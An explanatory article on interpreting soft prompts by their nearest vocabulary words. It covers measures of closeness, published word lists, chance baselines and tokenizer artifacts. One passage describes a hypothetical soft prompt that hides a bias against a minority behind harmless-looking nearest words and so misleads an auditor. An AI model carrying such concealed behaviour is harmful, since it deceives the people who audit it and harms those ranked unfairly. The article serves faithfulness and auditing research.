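# Reading Learned Soft Prompts Through Their Nearest Words

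## Soft prompts and how their nearest words are found

A soft prompt, also called a continuous prompt, is a short sequence of vectors that steers an already trained language model, or a model that handles both text and images, towards a particular task. Gradient descent, rather than a person, finds the vectors from examples of the task. They enter the model where the vectors for ordinary words would go, and the model itself stays unchanged. Because a soft prompt lies in the same space as the model's vocabulary, researchers often try to read it by listing the words closest to each of its vectors. These words may not describe what the soft prompt does, and the researchers who published early lists in 2021 already had doubts about this.

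### Tokens, embeddings and the frozen model

A language model takes in text as tokens rather than letters. A small program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, which can be whole common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks or symbols. The vocabulary is the full list of possible tokens. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* that it includes fragments such as "hu", which occurs in "hug" and "human".

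Every token has one row in a table called the embedding matrix. For $V$ tokens and rows of width $d$, this matrix $E$ is $V \times d$, and its row $e_w$ is the embedding of token $w$. In CLIP, $d$ is 512; in current language models, it is several thousand. To process a sentence, the model looks up the row for each token, stacks the rows in order and passes the stack to its first layer. From that layer on, the model computes with vectors and does not use the spelling of the words.

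A frozen model is one whose weights, including its embedding matrix $E$, are no longer updated. A text prompt can only feed the model rows of $E$, so each position has $V$ options. In a soft prompt, each position can hold any point in the $d$-dimensional embedding space. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) uses soft prompts for object detection. After training, its method appends the learned vectors to the embedding matrix as extra rows and registers a new token for each. These tokens function as new words for the model, though they have no dictionary definitions, and standard serving software can handle them like any other input.

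### How training produces the vectors

The usual recipe for language models is prompt tuning, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, introduced on T5, a family of text-to-text models from Google. It needs a frozen model with weights $\theta$ and a dataset of inputs $x$ with correct outputs $y$. Then:

1. Choose a length $L$ and create a matrix $P$ of $L$ vectors of width $d$, filled with starting values.
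2. Take a training example, look up the embeddings $X$ of its input, and join $P$ to them, giving one longer sequence $[P; X]$.
3. Run the frozen model on that sequence and compute the loss, which is large when the model gives the correct output a low probability.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $P$, by working backwards through every layer of the model.
5. Subtract a small multiple of that gradient from $P$, change nothing else, and go back to step 2.

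In symbols, training looks for

$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P \in \mathbb{R}^{L \times d}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid [P; X])\big].$$

The loss in this formula depends only on the model's output, and no term keeps a vector near a word's embedding. A vector that started as a token's embedding will normally end up at a point that is not any token's embedding, so any reading has to match it to tokens after training.

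Researchers have chosen the starting values in different ways. Lester and colleagues compared random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, the embeddings of tokens sampled from the 5,000 most common, and the embeddings of the task's answer labels (with sampled tokens in any remaining positions). The labels worked best on small models, but the differences disappeared at the largest size, 11 billion parameters. The starting word, the token whose embedding a vector is set to before training, may therefore matter little for the score, but it matters more for the reading because it is often still the vector's nearest word after training.

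Soft prompts are much smaller than the models they steer. A five-vector prompt for the largest T5 contains 20,480 numbers. Lester and colleagues used 100 vectors and 30,000 training steps by default. With these settings, the largest T5 scored as well on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language-understanding tasks, as it did when all its weights were retrained.

The method is still used, now on much harder tasks. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model that reinforcement learning has made better at mathematics, coding or multi-step computer tasks. It then trains a soft prompt of 256 vectors so that the weaker model from before that training imitates the stronger one. In 22 of 23 settings, the soft prompt recovered at least 90% of the improvement, though these figures are somewhat inflated because the team picked the best checkpoint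 on the same benchmarks it reports. In one of the models, each vector has a width of 2,880, so the soft prompt consists of 737,280 numbers that carry most of what reinforcement learning added but that a person can't read.

The nearest-word reading suits learned vectors that enter the model only at the input. Prefix tuning, a related method, also inserts learned vectors at every later layer, where the embedding matrix is no longer the natural comparison.

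### Context vectors in image classifiers

Many of the best-known word lists come from image classification. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which map pictures and sentences into the same vector space. To classify a photograph without further training, a user writes a sentence for each class ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat"), encodes the sentences, and picks the class whose sentence vector makes the smallest angle with the image vector. The wording affects accuracy a lot. Zhou and colleagues report that adding "a" before the class name raised accuracy on one dataset by more than five points.

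Their method, Context Optimization or CoOp, replaces the hand-written words around the class name with $M$ learned vectors. For class $i$, whose name has the embedding $c_i$, the text encoder receives

$$t_i = [v_1, v_2, \dots, v_M, c_i],$$

and the probability that an image with feature vector $f$ belongs to class $i$ is

$$p(y = i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(g(t_i), f)/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(\cos(g(t_j), f)/\tau)},$$

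where $g$ is the frozen text encoder and $\tau$ a constant that CLIP learned in its own training. The loss is the ordinary classification error on a few labelled images per class, from one to sixteen. Its gradient runs back through the text encoder and changes only $v_1, \dots, v_M$.

By default CoOp uses 16 vectors, starts them from small random numbers, and shares them across all classes. Variants put the class name in the middle of the vectors or learn a separate set of vectors for each class. Average accuracy was 72.65% whether four vectors started from "a photo of a" or from random numbers.

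The class name stays in the input as normal text, so the learned vectors don't have to identify the object and may encode something much vaguer. CLIP's text encoder also outputs a vector rather than text, so the model can't explain its soft prompt in words.

Models that read images and write text fall between the two settings. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, the soft prompt has only one to three vectors, which sit between the image and the written question. Each vector starts as the embedding of a single space character, which is meant to leave the question's meaning unchanged.

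### The nearest-word procedure

Given a trained soft prompt with vectors $p_1, \dots, p_L$ and the embedding matrix $E$ of the same model, the procedure is short:

1. Take one vector $p_l$.
2. Compare it with all $V$ rows of $E$ under some measure of closeness.
3. Sort the tokens by that measure and write down the first, or the first five.
4. Do the same for the remaining vectors, and set out the results in order.

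Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, write the top-one version as $\arg\min_{w} D(e_w, p_l)$ and leave $D$ open. It is the simplest projection, that is, the simplest rule for turning a soft prompt vector into text. The literature fills in $D$ in three ways:

$$\text{Euclidean distance: } \lVert p - e_w \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k (p_k - e_{w,k})^2} \quad \text{(smallest wins)}$$

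$$\text{cosine similarity: } \frac{p \cdot e_w}{\lVert p \rVert \, \lVert e_w \rVert} \quad \text{(largest wins)}$$

$$\text{dot product: } p \cdot e_w = \textstyle\sum_k p_k \, e_{w,k} \quad \text{(largest wins)}$$

Zhou and colleagues use Euclidean distance for CoOp, and Lester and colleagues use cosine similarity, but neither team justifies its choice. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, take the token with the highest dot product. GPT-2, the model they study, also scores candidates for the next token by dot product. It uses the same embedding matrix for input and output, and multiplies each token's row by the final hidden state.

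The three measures can disagree completely. Suppose the space has two dimensions, the learned vector is $(2, 1)$, and the vocabulary holds three words.

| Word | Embedding | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | **1.00** | 2.5 |
| B | (2, 0) | **1.00** | 0.89 | 4 |
| C | (3, −1) | 2.24 | 0.71 | **5** |

A is nearest by cosine similarity because it points in the same direction as the learned vector, though it is half as long. B is nearest by Euclidean distance. C has the largest dot product because it is long, even though it is the furthest away and points in the least similar direction.

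Dot product, cosine and Euclidean distance can give different lists of nearest words because they differ in how they account for the length of a word's embedding. For a fixed $p$, the nearest word is the one with the largest $p \cdot e_w$ by dot product, the largest $p \cdot e_w / \lVert e_w \rVert$ by cosine, and the largest $p \cdot e_w - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert e_w \rVert^2$ by Euclidean distance. If all embeddings had the same length, the three measures would always agree.

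The length of the learned vector also matters, but only for Euclidean distance. Scaling $(2, 1)$ to $(8, 4)$ changes the nearest word by Euclidean distance from B to C, but doesn't change the nearest word by cosine or dot product.

The dot product can also fail to match a word's own embedding to that word. For the embedding of A, $(1, 0.5)$, the scores are 1.25 for A, 2 for B and 2.5 for C, so a prompt consisting of the word A would be read as C. Euclidean distance and cosine do not have this problem, unless two tokens share an embedding or a direction.

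The procedure loses information under any of the measures. A word has one embedding, but infinitely many vectors have that word as their nearest neighbour, as Khashabi and colleagues stress. The procedure divides the space into one region per token and records only which region a vector falls in. In the toy vocabulary, $(2, 1)$ and $(2, 0.1)$ both map to B under Euclidean distance, although a model given them as input may respond quite differently.

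### Why people want a reading

The clearest reason to read soft prompts is to audit them. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants by their résumés. The customer cannot interpret an array of numbers, so the company supplies the nearest words, which describe the task harmlessly. But the soft prompt ranks members of some minority lower, and the customer's test cases include none of them. A reliable reading would reveal the bias. Here the words falsely reassure the customer, which is worse than having no reading at all. The scenario is hypothetical, but soft prompts are easy to share, and Zhang and colleagues warn that small attachable modules could make it easier to distribute behaviour that needs a safety evaluation.

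Another reason to read soft prompts is to debug them. Someone who wrote a bad text prompt could reread it and look for the mistake, but soft prompts sometimes fail badly and their numbers don't show why. On one dataset in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, the frozen model scored 27.6 in mean average precision (a detection score from 0 to 100) with no soft prompt, and 5.9 with a trained soft prompt of eight vectors.

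Soft prompts are also harder to reuse than text. A soft prompt is tied to the model it was trained with, and Zhang and colleagues note that moving to a new model means training again. Loading the old vectors into a different model helps a little. In the detection study, vectors trained on one model raised a newer model's average score from 9.9 to 10.7, but the same vectors gave 14.7 on their original model. Anyone can paste text into any model, edit it, or send it to a commercial service that accepts only words. Patel and colleagues also hope that a readable soft prompt could teach people to write better prompts by hand.

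All this would apply to any method of adapting a model. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) observe in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* that soft prompts are different because they share a space with the vocabulary, so a soft prompt vector always has a nearest word, whereas a change to a model's weights has no obvious one. Even a random vector has a nearest word, so getting a list of words is no evidence that the list means anything.

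### Readable is not the same as faithful

Lester and colleagues say an ideally interpretable prompt would be natural language that clearly describes the task, asks for a result, and makes it easy to see why the model behaved as it did. This ideal combines two properties, being readable as an instruction and explaining the model's behavior, and a prompt can have one without the other.

One is readability, which Patel and colleagues call scrutability: can a person make sense of the words? They measure it by perplexity, a number that is low when a language model finds a text predictable:

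$$\text{perplexity}(w_1, \dots, w_L) = \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{L} \textstyle\sum_{i} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\Big).$$

It is a rough proxy. A repetitive string of common words can score well and still tell a reader nothing.

The other property is fidelity, or faithfulness, which is whether the text describes what the soft prompt makes the model do. A perfectly faithful text can be gibberish. Patel and colleagues searched over ordinary tokens for a prompt that would make a small language model classify film reviews as positive or negative, and one result, "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", reached 81% accuracy. Those five words are the whole prompt, so they are a perfectly faithful reading of it, but they explain nothing. The opposite failure, fluent text unrelated to the model's behaviour, is the dangerous one for an auditor, and Khashabi and colleagues produced such text on purpose.

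Fidelity, unlike readability, can't be judged just by looking at the text. Patel and colleagues propose three ways to measure it: the distance between each learned vector and its nearest word, the difference between the model's outputs with the soft prompt and with the text, and the difference in task performance. The distance is the easiest to compute but the weakest evidence, since a frozen model may not treat nearby vectors alike. Comparing outputs is stricter than comparing performance, because two prompts can reach the same accuracy with different mistakes.

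The performance comparison is the replacement test: remove the soft prompt, insert the text read from it, and see how much of the effect remains. With $A_0$ for the score without any prompt, $A_{\text{soft}}$ for the soft prompt and $A_{\text{text}}$ for the text, the share that remains is

$$\frac{A_{\text{text}} - A_0}{A_{\text{soft}} - A_0}.$$

On images of lacrosse games, for example, the score in the detection study is 14.2 without a prompt, 24.0 with the soft prompt and 17.6 with its nearest words, so the nearest words keep about 35% of the gain. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's argument in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that faithfulness comes in degrees and can hold for some tasks or inputs and not for others. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for explanations that assign relevance scores to parts of a model's input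 or workings. The relevance scores must predict what happens when someone intervenes, and the intervention must leave the model in a state that its training prepared it for. The replacement test meets the second condition reasonably well because it puts ordinary tokens back into the input, though seldom in an order anyone would write.

Passing the replacement test is good evidence for a reading, but failing it is harder to interpret because a true reading may also fail. When Zhang and colleagues compared next-token probabilities, their mathematics soft prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the weaker model and the stronger one, mainly by making the weaker model check its intermediate results. Written instructions to check and verify the work closed at most 2.1%, even though "it makes the model check its work" seems to be a true description of the soft prompt.

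## What published word lists contain

The published lists contain a few words that suit the task and many that do not. Two lists from 2021, one for a text model and one for an image classifier, established the procedure that later teams have mostly repeated on other models.

### Clusters, labels and science words in T5

Lester and colleagues found the five nearest tokens, by cosine similarity, to each vector of their T5 soft prompts. They published examples and general observations rather than complete lists. A vector's five neighbours were usually related in meaning, such as "Technology", "technology", "Technologies", "technological" and "technologies" for one vector, and "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%" for another. They concluded that soft prompts learn "word-like" representations. They also reported that random vectors from the embedding space did not show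 such clusters, but gave no numbers and did not explain how they drew the vectors.

The resemblance among the five words says more about the vocabulary than about the vector. Forms of the same word lie close together in an embedding matrix, so a vector that comes near one of them comes near the others too. Let the learned vector $p$ have cosine similarity $c$ with "technology", and let "technology" have cosine similarity $s$ with "technologies". If the rest of $p$ has nothing to do with either word, then

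$$\cos(p, \text{technologies}) \approx c \cdot s.$$

Suppose the prompt vector's cosine with "technology" is $c = 0.3$, and the cosine between "technology" and its other forms is $s = 0.7$. The prompt vector's cosine with those forms would then be about $cs = 0.21$. The largest T5 has vectors of width 4,096 and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. If unrelated embeddings pointed in all directions equally (real ones only roughly do), the best match among them would have a cosine of only about 0.065, so the top five words would all be forms of "technology". But the direction of "technology" would account for just $c^2$, or 9%, of the prompt vector's squared length, and the frozen model might be responding mainly to the other 91%.

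The same arithmetic explains why random vectors don't form clusters. A random vector has a cosine of about 0.065 with its nearest word and about 0.045 with that word's relatives, so other unrelated words rank above the relatives. Clusters appear once $c \cdot s$ passes 0.065, which requires a $c$ of only about 0.1. The comparison therefore shows only that learned vectors point towards some word more than random vectors do. A vector could do this without learning anything, because the default T5 soft prompts start from answer labels and common tokens, and a vector that stays near its starting word keeps that word's relatives as neighbours. Lester and colleagues don't say which starting values their examples had.

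Lester and colleagues' observation about the answer labels is better evidence. When vectors started from the labels, the labels often stayed among their neighbours. But when vectors started from random numbers, the labels also turned up, as neighbours of several vectors at once. The starting values can't explain that, so training seems to have moved vectors towards the labels. The researchers suggest that the soft prompt stores the expected outputs for reference. Even if it does, the labels show only which answers are allowed, not how the model chooses between them. The paper doesn't report whether one task's labels appear in the soft prompts for other tasks.

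In soft prompts of 100 vectors, several vectors often had the same nearest neighbours. The team suggests that the soft prompt may have more capacity than it needs, or that it may be hard for the model to tie a piece of information to one position. A hub, a token that is a near neighbour of many unrelated vectors, would also produce this pattern.

The most quoted observation is that "science", "technology" and "engineering" were frequent neighbours in the soft prompts for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. About 20% of BoolQ's questions fall in a "Nature/Science" category, and Lester and colleagues suggest that the soft prompt may prepare the model for a scientific context, though they call for more investigation. But about 80% of the questions are about something else, and the paper gives no count of science words for the other seven SuperGLUE tasks. It would also be fairer to count vectors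 than words, because the clusters inflate the frequency. A single vector near "technology" supplies five of the 500 words in the top-five lists for 100 vectors.

### Sixteen vectors for each dataset in CoOp

Zhou and colleagues published a fuller record for CoOp, a table of the nearest word and its Euclidean distance for all 16 vectors on five datasets: ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object), Food101 (dishes), OxfordPets (cat and dog breeds), DTD (textures) and UCF101 (human actions). These are the first nine rows. "N/A" stands for a token in non-Latin characters.

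| Vector | ImageNet | Food101 | OxfordPets | DTD | UCF101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | potd (1.71) | lc (0.68) | tosc (2.60) | boxed (0.94) | meteorologist (1.54) |
| 2 | that (1.40) | enjoyed (0.53) | judge (1.26) | seed (1.05) | exe (0.98) |
| 3 | filmed (1.23) | beh (0.54) | fluffy (1.61) | anna (0.81) | parents (1.07) |
| 4 | fruit (1.49) | matches (0.56) | cart (1.40) | mountain (0.95) | masterful (0.95) |
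| 5 | ,… (1.59) | nytimes (0.70) | harlan (2.29) | eldest (0.71) | fe (1.36) |
| 6 | ° (1.75) | prou (0.59) | paw (1.31) | pretty (0.88) | thof (1.28) |
| 7 | excluded (1.24) | lower (0.54) | incase (1.22) | faces (0.79) | where (0.97) |
| 8 | cold (1.47) | N/A | bie (1.55) | honey (1.84) | kristen (1.19) |
| 9 | stery (1.61) | minute (0.57) | snuggle (1.16) | series (1.67) | imam (1.13) |

The remaining rows are similar. Four of the 16 entries for ImageNet are punctuation or symbols. The rows also mix word fragments, such as "lation", "warri" and "hel", with whole words, such as "asteroid" for pets and "seminar" for food.

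Zhou and colleagues call a few words "somewhat relevant": "enjoyed" for food, "fluffy" and "paw" for pets, and "pretty" for textures. They say the words make little sense when read in order. They draw no firm conclusion, because a vector's meaning need not correlate with its nearest word, and they conjecture that the vectors encode meanings beyond the existing vocabulary. The table can't settle this conjecture, because a vector would have odd neighbours either if no word expressed its meaning or if it had no expressible meaning.

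The distances don't separate relevant words from accidental ones. The closest word in the food column is "seminar", at 0.527, just ahead of "enjoyed" at 0.531. In the pets column, "snuggle" is the closest and "paw" is fourth, but "asteroid" is closer than "fluffy". Distances also differ in scale between the columns, ranging from 0.53 to 0.70 for food and from 1.16 to 2.60 for pets. CoOp's random starting values give each vector a length of about 0.45, so for some of the pet vectors, even the nearest word in the vocabulary is several times that length away.

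The relevant words also do not match the gains in accuracy. With 16 labelled images per class, CoOp beat hand-written prompts by over 20 percentage points on textures, where the team found one relevant word. Pets and food, which had the other three between them, were among its weakest results. On food the soft prompt did worse than the hand-written one, which the team attributes to noisy training images. Five datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but on food there was no improvement for "enjoyed" to explain.

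### Later lists for image models

PRE is a variant of CoOp in which a small trained network adjusts the vectors before they enter CLIP's text encoder. *PRE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) lists the nearest words for four vectors on each of eight datasets, once using a recurrent network, which passes information along the sequence of vectors, and once using a transformer.

They concede that most of the words are hard to interpret, but see some connections. They take "wild" and "mountain" for pets to refer to the surroundings in the photographs, "tail" for aircraft to refer to the part of the plane that distinguishes the models, and "consecutive" and "line" to describe textures. They stress that both network designs produced the two texture words. But the two rows for textures are identical in all four words and all four distances, to four decimal places. Two separately trained networks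 would not produce identical rows, so a copying error is much more likely. The food rows also share a distance, 0.7646, in the same position, but the word there is "color" in one table and "losing" in the other.

The two designs share no words on the other seven datasets. For pets, the recurrent network gives "ol", "moves", "wild" and "mountain", and the transformer gives "sep", "line", "living" and "marked". For aircraft, the recurrent network gives "can", "independent", "tail" and "campaigner", and the transformer gives "nail", "cranl", "mor" and "wound". Yet the two designs perform almost equally well, with average accuracies of 82.02% and 82.05% on the classes they trained on and 71.90% and 71.55% on classes held back from training. If "tail" described something the classifier needs to tell aircraft apart, some equivalent should probably appear in both lists.

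*UP-DP* (Li, Behpour and colleagues, 2023) trained four vectors for BLIP-2, another model that combines images and text. The aim was to choose which images in an unlabelled collection people should label, so training used no labels or class names, only an objective that groups similar images together. The paper lists ten words for each of seven datasets and describes them as "selected meaningful words" from among the nearest ones. The number of omitted words is unknown, so these lists are weaker evidence than CoOp's complete table.

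Li and colleagues consider "wood" relevant to satellite images (some show forest), "plane" and several numbers relevant to aircraft, and "butterfly" relevant to flowers. They also noticed that the same words recurred across unrelated datasets. "Learn" is in five of the seven lists, and "saint" is in the lists for pets, flowers and Caltech101 (a collection of everyday objects). Someone who saw only the pets list might think "saint" referred to the Saint Bernard.

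The team suggests that these shared words could explain why a soft prompt trained on one dataset also improves the model's image features on others. Their figures give this little support. The soft prompt for pets, whose list lacks "learn", averaged 0.840 accuracy across the seven datasets, better than four of the five soft prompts whose lists include it. A word could also appear in many lists because it is a hub or because the soft prompts had the same starting values, even if it has no bearing on the task.

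### Lists from 2026

Recent lists look more readable, mainly because of how the vectors started. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) trains single vectors that make Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B answer in a given language or at a given length. The nearest word to the French vector is "French", and the language vectors have cosine similarities of 0.44 to 0.52 with their nearest words. The length vectors are near numbers such as "50" and "70". Each vector started as the average embedding of the words in the matching instruction, and the paper attributes the resemblance to this. Another vector, trained to combine two behaviours, started at zero, and training pushed it away from the directions of the others. It is not close to any interpretable region of the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which 84–100% of the vectors in each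 model still have their starting word as their nearest word.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* contains a more informative experiment, because it changes what the soft prompt has to learn and checks whether the nearest neighbours change. The search covers stored vectors for small image patches as well as the vocabulary. The nearest patches showed the object in question only when the researchers removed the class name from the written question, so that the soft prompt had to stand in for it. When the class name stayed, the paper interprets the vectors as general task instructions. The neighbours therefore reflected what the soft prompt had to supply, at least when the class name was missing. CoOp also keeps the class name in the input, so object words are probably the wrong thing to look for in its lists.

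### How many relevant words chance would produce

Finding "paw" in a list for pets is impressive only if a random list would seldom contain anything as good. Suppose a generous reader would accept a fraction $q$ of the vocabulary as relevant to the task. The probability that $n$ words drawn at random include at least one relevant word is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

With $q$ at 2%, a list of 16 words has a 28% probability of including at least one relevant word. Listing the five nearest words for each of the same 16 vectors gives 80 words and raises the probability to 80%. That figure assumes the 80 words are independent, but neighbours come in clusters, so the true probability lies between 28% and 80%. For a soft prompt of 100 vectors, listing one word per vector gives a probability of 87%.

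CoOp's table has 75 readable entries, of which the team called four relevant. If 2% of random words would seem relevant, we would expect 1.5 such entries on average, and four or more only 6% of the time. If 5% would, we would expect 3.75 on average, and four or more about half the time. So the table is either mildly surprising or in line with chance, depending on this percentage, which nobody has measured. The higher figure is plausible because readers decide what counts as relevant after seeing the words. For example, "potd" is social-media shorthand for "photo of the day", and a reader looking for connections could count both it and "filmed" as relevant to classifying pictures.

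The pets column is the hardest to explain by chance. If "snuggle" counts along with "fluffy" and "paw", three of its 15 readable words are relevant. If each word had a 2% chance of being relevant by coincidence, at least one of the five columns would have three or more relevant words about 1.5% of the time. At 5%, this would happen about 17% of the time. These words may well reflect something in the training images or in the captions that CLIP learned from. Testing this would require comparing them with lists that can't be about pets.

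### The controls a list needs

One such comparison uses random vectors of the same lengths as the learned ones. Someone who doesn't know which lists come from random vectors marks the relevant words in all of them, and the share marked in the random vectors' lists is a measured value of $q$. Lester and colleagues made a similar informal comparison, but they looked for clusters rather than relevance to the task.

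Word lists from learned prompts need to be compared with lists from other tasks as well as lists from random vectors, because training may push vectors towards the same few words whatever the task. The published tables already allow a rough check. Several of the words that researchers singled out as relevant to a task, or words of the same kind, also appear in the lists for unrelated tasks.

| Word | Task it is supposed to fit | Also a nearest word for |
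|---|---|---|
| butterfly | flowers (Li and colleagues) | everyday objects (same paper) |
| numbers | aircraft (Li and colleagues) | everyday objects ("2019", "three") and textures ("six", "three") (same paper) |
| line | textures (Pham and colleagues) | pets and cars (same paper) |
| mountain | pets (Pham and colleagues) | textures (Zhou and colleagues, with a different version of CLIP) |

In a stricter version of the test, readers match the lists to the tasks without seeing the headings. With five lists and five tasks, random guessing gets one match right on average, and all five right once in 120 attempts. Nobody has to decide which words count as relevant. Readers could probably match CoOp's pets column to its task, but it is much less clear that they could tell the columns for food and human actions apart.

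The remaining control is to train again on the same task with a different random seed, which changes the starting values and the order of the examples. If a word describes what the task requires, it or a closely related word should appear again. Two lists of 16 words drawn at random from CLIP's vocabulary would share a word only about 0.5% of the time, so even one repeated word would deserve attention, provided that it is absent from the lists for other tasks and that the two runs did not start from the same words. This comparison would have taken little extra work, since Zhou and colleagues and Pham and colleagues both averaged their accuracies over three runs, and Lester and colleagues trained five soft prompts for every SuperGLUE task to combine their predictions. None of the three papers compares the nearest words across runs.

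## Why word fragments, stop words and odd tokens appear

Many of the stranger entries in nearest-word lists may come from the vocabulary rather than from the soft prompt. The tokenizer determines which strings can appear, and the embeddings are arranged so that some tokens are close to far more vectors than other tokens are. Researchers have mostly measured these effects on the embeddings of ordinary tokens, so it is partly an inference that the same effects occur with soft prompts.

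### How a vocabulary fills with fragments

CLIP and most current language models build their vocabularies by byte-pair encoding. The algorithm runs on a sample of text before anyone trains the model:

1. Split the text into single characters or bytes, and treat each one as a token.
2. Count how often each pair of tokens occurs side by side.
3. Join the most frequent pair into a new token, and keep the two old tokens in the vocabulary.
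4. Go back to step 2 until the vocabulary reaches the planned size.

Suppose a tiny text contains "hug" ten times, "human" eight times, "man" five times and "can" twice. The first five merges are:

| Merge | New token | Times the pair occurs |
|---|---|---|
| h + u | hu | 18 |
| a + n | an | 15 |
| m + an | man | 13 |
| hu + g | hug | 10 |
| hu + man | human | 8 |

After the fifth merge, "hug" and "human" are single tokens, and "hu" no longer occurs in the tokenized text. But "hu" still has a row in the embedding matrix, so it can be a vector's nearest word. To split a new word, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so "hum" becomes "hu" and "m".

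CLIP's tokenizer lower-cases text and builds words by merging shorter pieces. Fragments in CoOp's table such as "stery", "lation" and "warri" are probably intermediate pieces of words like "mystery", "translation" and "warrior". The tokenizer also uses different tokens for the same letters depending on whether they end a word. The published lists don't show this difference, so a reader can't tell whether "hel" is a complete word or the start of "helmet".

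If word fragments are about as common in the nearest-word lists as in the vocabulary, chance is enough to explain them. In the first nine rows of CoOp's table, about nine of the 44 readable entries are fragments. If fragments make up a fifth of CLIP's vocabulary, 44 random entries would include about as many.

Some of the other oddities come from the text used to train the tokenizer. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found many pieces of usernames in GPT-2's vocabulary, including "TheNitrome", from "TheNitromeFan". They also traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a model for programming, to a single document in the tokenizer's training text. Many non-Latin characters take up several bytes, so byte-pair encoding that starts from bytes can also leave tokens that contain only part of a character and can't be displayed as text. A name or a string of symbols in a nearest-word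 list may therefore reflect an accident of tokenization that predates the soft prompt.

T5 uses a different method, Unigram, which starts from a large set of candidate pieces and discards the less useful ones. Land and Bartolo expect it to produce fewer such leftovers. This could help explain why Lester and colleagues' examples look cleaner than CoOp's, though Lester and colleagues published selected examples, while Zhou and colleagues published whole lists.

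### How frequency affects the length of an embedding

Training updates common tokens far more often than rare ones, and in many models this affects the length of their embeddings. In a model with separate matrices for input and output, the input embedding of a token that is absent from the current batch of text receives no gradient. Only weight decay can change it. Weight decay shrinks the weights by a small fraction at every step. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, the embedding of a token that never occurs is, after $t$ steps,

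$$e^{(t)} = (1 - \eta\lambda)^t \, e^{(0)}.$$

With $\eta = 0.0003$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, its length falls to about 5% of the starting value after 100,000 steps.

Land and Bartolo checked this on OLMo v1.7, an open model for which they could count how often each token occurred in the training data. The length of a token's input embedding correlated strongly with this count, from absent tokens to the most common ones. This relationship depends on how the model is trained. An earlier version of OLMo used no weight decay, and they had to look for its barely trained tokens in the output embeddings instead. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, weight decay affects only the weights in use at each step, so the embeddings of unseen tokens stay short but do not shrink to zero.

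A dot product rewards length directly. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, write the score of a token with embedding $e_w$ as the product of two lengths and a cosine. If both cosines are positive, token A scores higher than token B when

$$\frac{\lVert e_A \rVert}{\lVert e_B \rVert} > \frac{\cos\theta_B}{\cos\theta_A}.$$

When tokens are ranked by dot product, an embedding twice as long as another can rank first with just over half the cosine. Demeter and colleagues report that lengths varied widely in their models while angles fell into a narrow range, which would make length the main factor, but they don't publish those measurements. In a model like OLMo v1.7, a dot-product reading should lean towards common tokens, including stop words (frequent words, such as "the" and "that", which give little information about a text's topic).

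Euclidean distance often has the opposite bias, toward shorter embeddings. For a given cosine $c$ between the soft prompt vector $p$ and an embedding, the distance is smallest when the embedding has length $c\lVert p \rVert$. Nearest words usually have low cosines, so this length is short. At $c = 0.2$, the soft prompt vector would have to be more than five times as long as a typical embedding for longer embeddings to be closer.

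A simple check, which needs no new training, is to compare a learned vector's distance to its nearest word with the vector's length. The length is its distance to the origin, where every coordinate is zero. In CoOp's table, the vectors learned for food are farther from their nearest words than their own starting lengths. If training did not lengthen those vectors much, they are closer to the origin than to any word, and words with short embeddings are more likely to be nearest, even if they have little to do with food. Zhou and colleagues give neither the final lengths of the vectors nor the lengths of the word embeddings, so we can't tell from their table whether this happened.

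### Tokens that can never be nearest

Under the dot product, some tokens may be unable to come first for any vector at all. Demeter and colleagues prove this for tokens inside the convex hull of the other embeddings. The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains a set of points; in two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. A post titled *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random* gives a short proof. A point $e_0$ inside the hull is a weighted average of other embeddings, with positive weights $a_i$ that add up to 1. For any vector $p$,

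$$p \cdot e_0 = \sum_i a_i \,(p \cdot e_i) \le \max_i \; p \cdot e_i.$$

The score of $e_0$ is an average of other tokens' scores, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If $e_0$ is strictly inside the hull, its score can equal the largest only if $p$ is zero.

For example, suppose we add a fourth word, D, to the toy vocabulary of A at $(1, 0.5)$, B at $(2, 0)$ and C at $(3, -1)$, and place it at their average, $(2, -0.17)$. For the soft prompt vector $(2, 1)$, D scores 3.83, between A's 2.5 and C's 5. No other vector would put D first either. A comes last for this vector, but it is a corner of the triangle formed by A, B and C, so it comes first for some vectors, such as $(-1, 0)$.

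This rarely matters in larger models. Demeter and colleagues found thousands of interior words in small recurrent language models, but in one design the count fell from 6,155 to 2,064 when the embedding width rose from 50 to 200. Their test was also approximate. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) developed an exact test in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* and found no such tokens in seven language models, including GPT-2. They found some in 13 of 143 translation models, nearly all of them rare or garbled. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports none in two other transformer models. The convex hull therefore doesn't restrict dot-product readings of GPT-2, the model that Khashabi and colleagues studied.

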